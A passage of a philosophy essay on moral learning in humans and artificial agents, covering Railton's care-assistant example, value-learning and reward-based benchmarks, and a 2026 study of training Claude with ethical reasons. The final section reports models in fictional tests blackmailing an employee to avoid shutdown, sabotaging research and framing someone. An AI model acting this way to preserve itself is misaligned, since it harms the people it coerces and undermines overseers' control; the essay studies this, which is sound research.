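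People sometimes revise a principle to fit their judgement about a case and sometimes revise the judgement instead, according to experiments that Kumar and May describe in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*. In one, participants tended to agree strongly that in life-or-death situations we should do whatever saves the most lives. They became less confident in this principle after reading about someone who kills one patient and uses his organs to save five others. In another experiment, participants read an argument that evolution gave people an automatic aversion to incest and that this aversion may not be a good guide. They then found sex between consenting adult siblings more acceptable.

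Fanselow identifies two gaps in the method. It doesn't determine which revision is right, and it relies on moral intuitions without explaining why they deserve any trust. Rawls tried to reduce the risk of relying on mistaken intuitions by starting from judgements that people make calmly and with confidence. This excludes a harsh sentence that a judge gives because she is angry, but not a prejudice she has held calmly all her life.

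Reflective equilibrium also can't expose a bad outlook whose parts fit together. Wilson imagines a supporter of capital punishment whose principle, "a life for a life", fits with all his other beliefs. She asks why that fit should make an opponent concede anything to him. Levine adds that evil worldviews can be consistent, and that we can remove a conflict between two beliefs by ignoring one of them. He recommends having many beliefs, sharing some of them with other people, and treating few as beyond question. Someone who does this will still make mistakes, but other people will have more starting points for arguing with her.

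### Fewer mistakes by one's own lights

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks people rarely prove that a moral view is correct, but can often show that a change of view is an improvement. A change reduces error if it removes a contradiction, clears up a confusion or takes account of something the person had been ignoring. The person must be able to recognise her old mistake and explain why it had been convincing. Ideally, no change of this kind would lead her back to the old view, because she could return to it only by forgetting what she had noticed.

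Owen, for example, thinks his teenage daughter doesn't respect him because she argues with him. Then he remembers that he used to argue constantly with a teacher he revered. He realises that he has been confusing respect with obedience, which also explains why her arguments felt like contempt. He doesn't need a theory of what parents and children owe each other to know that his new view is better than the old one.

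But Owen could recognise his mistake only because he already cared more about respect than about obedience. A father who valued obedience for its own sake would have no confusion to clear up. A change can also feel like an improvement without being one. A man who joins a violent sect may say that he used to be naive and can now explain all his old doubts. He believes he has corrected an error, but if the sect controls what he reads and whom he meets, he has few chances to discover that he has made a worse one.

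### Living with the results

In Dewey's test of moral ideas, people state the problem that a principle should solve, live by the principle, and look at the results for everyone it affects, including results they didn't expect. They then revise the principle or their understanding of the problem. Unlike the other procedures, this one can produce evidence that nobody had beforehand.

Elizabeth Anderson applies this approach to Britain's abolition of slavery. Some defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would refuse to work and would take revenge on their former owners. After Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire in the 1830s, the predicted massacres did not happen, and many freed people kept working, often on their own land. Levine quotes a similar argument by the philosopher Richard Boyd, who treats political changes as natural experiments. Boyd thinks people could see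 how morally peculiar slavery was only after the first limited democracies gave them something to compare it with.

Results can refute a prediction, but people still have to decide which results matter. Jamaica produced much less sugar after emancipation, and many planters considered the experiment a failure. To call it a success, we have to care more about the freedom of the people who had been enslaved than about sugar production. Anderson argues that powerful people are bad judges of such experiments because they can safely ignore complaints, and that the resistance of enslaved people helped to correct this bias. This is a good reason to let the least powerful help judge the results, but it already assumes that their interests count. Like Railton's account of social unrest, the test also works poorly for people who can't protest.

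### Children who give up meat

From about the age of six, some children in meat-eating families decide on their own not to eat meat. Railton cites Karen Hussar and Paul Harris (2009), who found that these "independent vegetarians" were more likely than children from vegetarian families to say they wanted to reduce animals' suffering. He finds this striking because their families show them every day that eating meat is normal, and because the animals aren't part of anyone's in-group.

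This is some of the best evidence that moral learning can go beyond socialisation. Most children in meat-eating families don't become vegetarians, though, so it doesn't show that this usually happens. An independent vegetarian may also have learned from a friend or a film that farm animals suffer. She probably has to explain her diet far more often than a child whose parents don't eat meat either, which could be why she has a moral reason ready. Still, if she gives her real reason, she has applied a familiar concern about hurting animals to a case that her parents treat as an exception.

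Adults respond to similar reasons, though not very strongly. Kumar and May describe an experiment in which students in an ethics class studied either an argument against eating factory-farmed meat or an argument for giving to charity. Over the following weeks, those who studied the meat argument bought slightly more meatless meals in the campus dining hall. Professional ethicists are no better than other academics at returning library books or answering students' emails, though meat-eating is the one clear exception to this pattern.

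### Biased samples and contact between groups

A learner can reason well and still go wrong if her data are bad, as Greene also argues. Railton uses this idea to explain implicit bias, a quick and often unintended tendency to associate a group with good or bad qualities. Every child grows up in one family and one part of society, so she sees an unrepresentative sample of people.

Suppose 5 per cent of the people in a group commit crimes, the same rate as everyone else. A boy who lives far away knows of 40 members of this group, mostly from the news, and 10 of them are criminals, so he estimates the rate at 25 per cent. He then moves to a mixed neighbourhood and gets to know 60 more, of whom 3 are criminals. If he simply adds them to his sample, his estimate falls to 13 out of 100, or 13 per cent, which is still far too high. He would do better if he also realised that criminals are overrepresented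 in the news because reporters look for crimes.

Railton prefers this explanation to the idea that people have an inborn bias towards "us" and against "them". He points out that implicit bias isn't fully established until about age six, and that it tends to favour groups with high status. Children from stigmatised groups often absorb the negative stereotypes about their group, which a simple preference for one's own group wouldn't predict.

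However, a representative sample might not solve the problem. In a society that keeps one group poor, a child who observes everyone accurately will learn that members of this group are usually poor. Her mistake is to conclude that they are poor because of what they are like. To correct it, she needs to better understand what causes their poverty, such as unequal access to loans and good schools, and meeting more people won't necessarily teach her that.

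If biased samples cause prejudice, wider experience should reduce it. The reviews Railton cites, published between 1998 and 2008, suggest that mere exposure is not enough. Contact works best when people from different groups pursue a common goal, each contribute something and take one another's perspective. Most studies of contact can't show that it reduces prejudice, because less prejudiced people may be more willing to mix. In 2019, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed 27 experiments that avoided this problem by assigning contact at random. Contact usually reduced prejudice, but its effects on racial and ethnic prejudice were much weaker, and the reviewers found no such experiments on the racial or ethnic prejudices of people over 25.

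Claims about implicit bias need even more caution. In 2019, Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues combined 492 studies of attempts to change implicit associations. Many attempts changed people's scores slightly, but the researchers found no good evidence that this changed behaviour. Railton's claim that people can unlearn prejudice through contact is still reasonable, but it is better supported for the attitudes people express than for implicit bias.

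### How attitudes to homosexuality changed

Railton's favourite example of large-scale moral learning is the change in attitudes after many gay people came out. Within a few decades, attitudes to gay marriage changed dramatically, especially among the young, and measures of implicit bias changed too. This happened even though some psychologists had thought that hostility to homosexuality came from an automatic disgust that natural selection had built in.

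On his account, people already had much of the evidence they needed. Martin knew that his colleague was honest and kind, but he could count this as evidence about gay people only once he learned that the colleague was gay. This could explain how a prejudice that had lasted for centuries weakened so quickly, since millions of people were in a similar position.

*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* raises problems for causal claims of this sort. The critique is about moral reasoning, but its tests apply to Railton's account too:

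- The people who learned that they had gay friends must often be the same people who changed their minds. Both numbers could rise across a country with little overlap between the two groups.
- The discovery must come before the change of mind. Gay people may come out first to friends who already seem tolerant.
- Nothing else may be causing both. Education, personality or growing prosperity might make people more curious about others and also more tolerant.

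The critique also suggests that people may change because they sympathise with those they meet, without much reasoning. This would count against Kumar and Campbell but not against Railton, who regards sympathy as part of learning. Conformity is a more serious rival explanation for Railton. Perhaps a minority learned from gay friends and relatives, and many others then adopted the new attitude because it had become respectable. Those others would have been socialised into a better norm, and might have adopted a worse one just as easily.

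Individual histories can at least show the order of events. Kumar and May tell the story of Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation notorious for picketing military funerals and denouncing homosexuality. Friends she had made on Twitter asked her thoughtful questions and pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs, and she left the church in 2012. She says that their friendliness made her willing to listen, but that without the arguments she might never have changed her mind. She wasn't conforming to the people around her, most of whom belonged to the church. But her story doesn't show how many people have changed in the same way.

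### Can an explanation vindicate a moral change?

Victor Kumar thinks learning theory can help to justify some moral changes as well as explain them. Sceptics often argue that unconscious processes produce our moral intuitions, and that the reasons we give afterwards are rationalisations. Kumar replies that some of these processes are good ones. Suppose Martin says he changed his mind because he learned that gay relationships do no harm. If psychologists find that he revised his model of gay people in response to better information, they have shown that his stated reason is not a mere rationalisation. This supports his justification, though the reason would still have to be a good one.

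The obvious reply is that people learn terrible things by the same processes. Levine observes that nobody was a Nazi in 1800 and that millions were by 1930. They had listened to others and interpreted new information about Germany's defeat and the economic crises that followed. Kumar could answer that much of what they believed about Jews was false, so their learning was faulty even apart from its moral results. This is true, but accurate learning can also support an unjust norm. A planter's son may correctly understand that his family's comfort depends on slavery, and come to feel at ease with slavery for that reason.

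An explanation therefore has to show what the learner was responding to. Martin was responding to facts about the people his old attitude harmed, and he learned many of those facts from knowing one of them. He could explain his change of mind to them in terms they could accept. The planter's son was responding to his family's interests, and he could not expect a slave to accept "we live well because of your labour" as a justification. This comparison relies on impartiality and a concern with harm, so it won't persuade someone who rejects both. But a utilitarian and a Kantian could each use it to distinguish the two cases without first settling which of their theories is correct.

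## Moral learning in artificial agents

Artificial agents learn from data and feedback from people, so a machine could come to resemble either Martin or the planter's son. Railton thinks we can build machines like Martin. Kiener, in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, reports that Railton is concerned mainly with the partly intelligent systems people already use, not with a future superintelligence. According to the University of Oxford's *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, Railton asked in the lectures whether the learning methods that had succeeded at games and translation could also help machines identify moral issues.

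In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) calls an agent sensitive to ethical concerns if it can reliably detect what matters morally in a situation and respond appropriately. He argues that systems that drive cars, care for patients or help hire people need this sensitivity, because we wouldn't give such work to a person who lacked it.

### The care assistant

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton imagines a system that looks after an elderly person. One of her vital signs becomes worrying, and she asks the system not to report it. She may not like people knowing about it, or she may fear that the doctor will prescribe something unpleasant. Railton hopes the system would ask whether it should keep this from a doctor, since her preference may not be in her best interest.

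Suppose a patient, Vera, has asked an AI assistant not to report her readings, and her blood oxygen has been falling for two days. A system that simply adopted her preferences would say nothing, while one that reported every bad reading would ignore her wishes. To do better, the assistant has to work out what will probably happen to her without treatment, whether she understands this, and how much a report would harm her privacy and trust. The same request would deserve a different response if she instead had slightly high blood pressure and had already decided with her doctor not to take tablets.

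A test of the assistant could measure three different things:

- Recognition. The assistant represents Vera's danger as a reason to tell the doctor and her wish for privacy as a reason not to.
- Action. These considerations affect what it does. An assistant could list both and then do whatever its owner rewards.
- Agreement with people. It reports readings when most nurses would. It could manage this by learning that nurses report oxygen levels below a certain number, without representing Vera's interests at all.

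Railton doesn't think the assistant needs feelings to do this. It could infer Vera's goals from her behaviour and give them weight for their own sake in its decisions. He compares this to translation, where a system could find a suitable English version of "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" ("Where are the snows of yesteryear?") without feeling nostalgic. This seems right, but a child who learns from her brother's misery gains knowledge and a motive to act on it at the same time. A machine without sympathy needs some other reason to give Vera's goals weight, which has to come from its designers or its training.

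Railton hopes that moral sensitivity will grow out of the abilities that make a system good at dealing with people. It would then be hard to remove without making the system less intelligent in other ways. He points out that manipulative people can do well by exploiting a community, but that exploitation is not the main strategy in any known human community. Similarly, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage. These examples show that communities need cooperative members, but not that every capable member must be cooperative, and a single machine might do very well as an exploiter.

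### Building for the overlap

Railton is a moral realist, but he says there is a good chance that his moral and metaethical views are wrong, so he doesn't want engineers to wait for the one true theory. He compares them to someone building a robot that has to learn about its surroundings. Statisticians disagree about what counts as good evidence. Some are Bayesians, and others prefer the standard methods of social science. The engineer can leave this dispute unsettled and build a robot whose conclusions both sides would roughly accept, avoiding commitments that only an extreme version of one theory supports.

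In Vera's case, utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists can agree that her danger and her wishes both matter, and that the assistant should explain the reading to her and find out why she objects. If lack of oxygen has left her too confused to understand, most would want the doctor to know. But if she is lucid, knows she may die, and still objects, many Kantians would say that reporting the reading fails to respect her choice. A utilitarian might report it to save her life, unless this would lead other patients to hide their symptoms. The theories still overlap on what matters, but they now differ on what to do, so the designers have to choose a default that conflicts with some of them.

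Well-supported theories can also share a mistake. If engineers had built a machine to follow the judgments such theories shared in a century when most educated people accepted slavery, the machine would probably have accepted it too. Railton wants machines to be able to correct such errors, and hopes they will help us correct some of ours. But a machine can only do this if it sometimes departs from the judgments the theories share.

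### The risk that it disagrees with us and is wrong

Railton concedes that an autonomous system won't always agree with us and may be mistaken when it doesn't. The assistant could alarm Vera's doctor for no good reason, or respect her wishes when it should have called an ambulance. He asks only that the system be at least as likely to be right as we are. He also suggests training it by trying to tell its moral judgements apart from a person's. This test would measure agreement with people, so it would penalise the system for noticing a mistake that everyone else makes.

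When the interviewer asks how to balance the possible benefits against the risk of catastrophe, Railton says he wishes he had an answer. He adds that systems without any moral judgement of their own would also be dangerous, because they would be "very willing servants" of malicious people. He sees no good defence against such people except to develop more trustworthy systems that can work with the rest of us.

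This is a good argument for letting machines refuse orders, but refusing an order is different from overriding someone. If the assistant declines to delete Vera's readings, people can still decide what to do about them, whereas calling the doctor against her wishes makes the decision for her. Railton's chapter mostly discusses more modest powers, such as refusing a command, or suspending a goal and asking for advice when evidence of harm builds up. Refusals can do damage too, especially in an emergency. But someone could accept his argument about willing servants and still be far more cautious about letting machines intervene, particularly since every copy of a system might make the same mistake.

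### What designers supply and what the machine learns

Designers have to supply something before a machine can learn, and different approaches supply very different things.

| Approach | What designers supply | What the machine learns | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning values from behaviour and preferences | names of the values and experts' comparisons | what each value means in practice, and how much weight people give it | it can model people's choices |
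| Reward-based moral agents | ranked norms, and penalties for breaking them | which acts avoid the penalties | it acts as the norms require |
| Language models trained on reasons | a description of good character, and examples of good reasoning | how to apply these to new cases | it behaves well in situations unlike its training |

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the first approach. They give the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Suppose the driver gives efficiency a weight of w and sustainability a weight of 1 − w. If she takes the highway, then

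−2.1w − 1.2(1 − w) > −1.8w − 2.0(1 − w)

and so w is less than about 0.73. Each further choice can narrow the range. The scores themselves come from a separate stage, in which experts say which of two routes better serves each value.

A machine that learns in this way can discover what people value, but not whether they are right to value it. If Vera cares much more about privacy than about her health, for example, the machine will learn that priority and keep her secret. It also cannot represent pedestrians' safety as a value if its designers leave it off the list. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say their model is basically consequentialist, because it adds up how far each option promotes each value.

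To test reward-based agents, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent pulls a lever, which kills three others, or pushes one bystander onto the track. The designers rank two norms, "avoid personal harm" and "minimise deaths". The higher norm counts 200 times as much as the lower:

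score = (200 × compliance with the higher norm + compliance with the lower norm) / 201

Compliance runs from 0 to 1. Only the push breaks the norm against personal harm, and each death lowers compliance with the other norm by 0.2. This gives the following scores.

| Act | "Avoid personal harm" ranked higher | "Minimise deaths" ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 0.997 | 0.403 |
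| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

A high score therefore means that the agent follows its designers' ranking, whatever that ranking is. In one scenario that involved self-sacrifice, an agent that learned only from rewards for completing its task scored 0.192, while one that also received penalties for breaking norms scored 0.996. An agent that acted at random scored 0.955, so the task rewards alone made the agent much worse than chance, and adding the penalties made it only slightly better than chance. The penalties made a larger difference in Switch7, a more complex scenario, where the scores were 0.042 without penalties, 0.786 with them and 0.051 at random. In Switch7 too, the agent learned to act on norms that it did not have to discover.

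### Stating the task without choosing a theory

Two proposals from 2026 try to describe what a moral machine has to do without first deciding which ethical theory is true. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, start from distinctions that philosophers draw in every normative theory, such as those between a right act, a good outcome, a fitting response and a reason. Suppose two agents give money to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most of the doctors have brown eyes. They perform the same act, but only the first does it for the right reason. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree on this, even if they give different explanations of why the deaths are a reason to give.

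Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a reinforcement learner has a moral standard only if its designers give it a moral reward function, separate from the rewards for its other goals. They criticise an earlier system that taught Pac-Man not to eat ghosts, because the rewards it inferred from demonstrations mixed moral penalties with ordinary success in the game. They prefer a design with several ranked moral values, because it can represent more than one kind of moral reason. But the ranking is fixed, whereas people think that a promise to meet a friend can outweigh someone's welfare in some cases but not others.

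Another of Knoks and Slavkovik's examples shows how little their account requires of the moral reward function. In "Cake or Death", a machine doesn't know whether it is right to bake cakes for three people or to kill them. It receives a reward of 1 for baking if baking is right, and 3 for killing if killing is right. If the two possibilities are equally likely and a wrong choice earns nothing, its expected reward is 0.5 for baking, 1.5 for killing and 2 for asking first. So it asks, and kills the three people if the answer is "death". They find this moral theory "very odd", but count it as a strength that the system has a moral reward function at all. Their account doesn't specify what the reasons are, which keeps it neutral between utilitarians and Kantians but also means that it doesn't rule out a function that rewards murder, whereas Railton's criterion about harm would rule one out.

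Their account is also less neutral between moral theories as a design for artificial agents than as a vocabulary. They admit that reasons seem to come in different kinds, while rewards are numbers that can always be added up. A Kantian can talk about reasons and still deny that a good agent maximises a score.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, begin instead with the limits on any agent's time and computing power. An agent can consider more people and relationships, which they call breadth, or trace the consequences further into the future, which they call depth. In a simple version of their model,

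cost = breadth + breadth × depth

With a budget of 100, an agent that tracks 10 people and relationships can look ahead 9 steps, but one that tracks 20 can look ahead only 4.

They illustrate this with an online network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops extreme views from spreading. One who looks ten steps ahead will sanction only the extremists, because resentment at the connector's punishment eventually spreads to everyone. Similarly, if Vera's assistant looks only a day ahead, it may miss that patients who can't trust it will stop letting it take readings.

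Kanwal and colleagues say that they are not arguing for any particular ethical theory. But they define the true moral value of a course of action as

Σ γᵗ × welfare at time t

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later welfare count for less. A utilitarian agent uses this formula as far ahead as it can. They model Kantian and other duty-based ethics as the same formula with some acts forbidden, and contractualism (the view that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects) as concern for whoever does worst. On this account, rules are useful shortcuts for agents who can't calculate everything. Kantians think that an agent with unlimited computing power should keep its promises too, but the formula treats this as a mistake whenever breaking a promise produces more welfare.

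Even if "welfare" includes the badness of betrayal, the formula would usually recommend one betrayal to prevent five, which many Kantians reject. Utilitarians may also object, because if the discount factor γ is 0.9, suffering ten steps from now counts about a third as much as suffering now. The framework is useful for comparing agents that already share a goal, but it is less neutral than Railton's criteria, which don't require everything to fit into one sum.

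### Do language models notice what matters?

Language models can discuss moral problems in ordinary words, so researchers can check which considerations they mention. *MOREBENCH* (2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas. The criteria cover how well an answer identifies and weighs the relevant considerations, not which verdict it reaches. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, the two sets of arguments scored about the same, 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

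The researchers tested 14 models from 2025 on half of the dilemmas. They used another language model to grade the reasoning that each model wrote before its answer, or a summary of that reasoning. On average, the models met 52.7 per cent of the criteria for identifying considerations, 47.9 per cent of those for weighing them against each other, and 81.1 per cent of those for avoiding illegal or harmful advice. The last score may be higher partly because a model also gets credit for leaving out things it shouldn't say. Scores for weighing ranged from 26.9 to 65.1 per cent across the models.

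These scores bear on Railton's hope that moral sensitivity comes with general intelligence. They barely correlated with the models' scores in mathematics, coding or general reasoning, and the largest model in a family was often not the best. But 14 models is a small sample. The researchers also suspect that small models scored well because they write out more of their steps, while large ones can leave some unstated. The test would give no credit to a nurse who sees at once that Vera is in danger but doesn't list her reasons.

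A smaller set of 150 dilemmas tested whether models can reason within a given theory. The models met 65.9 per cent of the criteria for Kantian reasoning and 64.8 per cent for utilitarian reasoning, but only 58.0 per cent for virtue ethics. A machine that reasons less well within virtue ethics may misjudge where the theories agree, which matters if it is designed to rely on that agreement.

### Training with reasons

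A model can mention the right considerations without acting on them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In one fictional test, a model learns from emails that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models that decided to blackmail him often wrote that this was an "ethical gray area" and could count as blackmail, but that they had to protect their goal.

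The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of the extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of refusing to misbehave in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explained the ethical reasons | 3% |
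| A larger set of examples with reasons | 1% |

Examples of the right act helped surprisingly little until they included reasons, which fits Railton's view that moral learning requires more than copying verdicts. However, the examples with reasons may also have taught the model to defer to people, which would prevent blackmail too. To produce the best set, the researchers instructed Claude to be honest, follow established norms and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instruction before training. Deference alone would not help Vera's assistant, which has to decide when not to defer to her.

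Another result is harder to explain by copying. In a different set of examples, a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. These conversations are very unlike a test in which Claude itself has to act, yet they reduced misbehaviour as much as the larger set of examples with reasons, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. When the researchers did not have Claude rewrite its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. Claude seems to have applied what it learned from other people's dilemmas to its own, somewhat as Nina would if the party taught her something about her memoir.

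In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. These experiments measure how well Claude meets Anthropic's standard of good behaviour, which the constitution supplies. The choice of standard hardly matters for blackmail, because the main moral theories all condemn it, but it would matter a great deal where they disagree, such as over a lucid patient who refuses treatment.

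The improvements also have limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like those in the tests, almost never used blackmail. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training drew on the broader methods. The researchers warn that such narrow training makes misbehaviour harder to detect but does little to reduce it overall. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct may have depended partly on the role it was playing. Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour than the less capable Sonnet 4, which counts against the idea that intelligence alone brings moral sensitivity.

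Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and they accept that Claude might still cause harm in situations their tests don't cover. A more direct test of moral learning would change one detail at a time, such as whether Vera understands her condition, and check whether the system's stated reasons and its action both change as they should.
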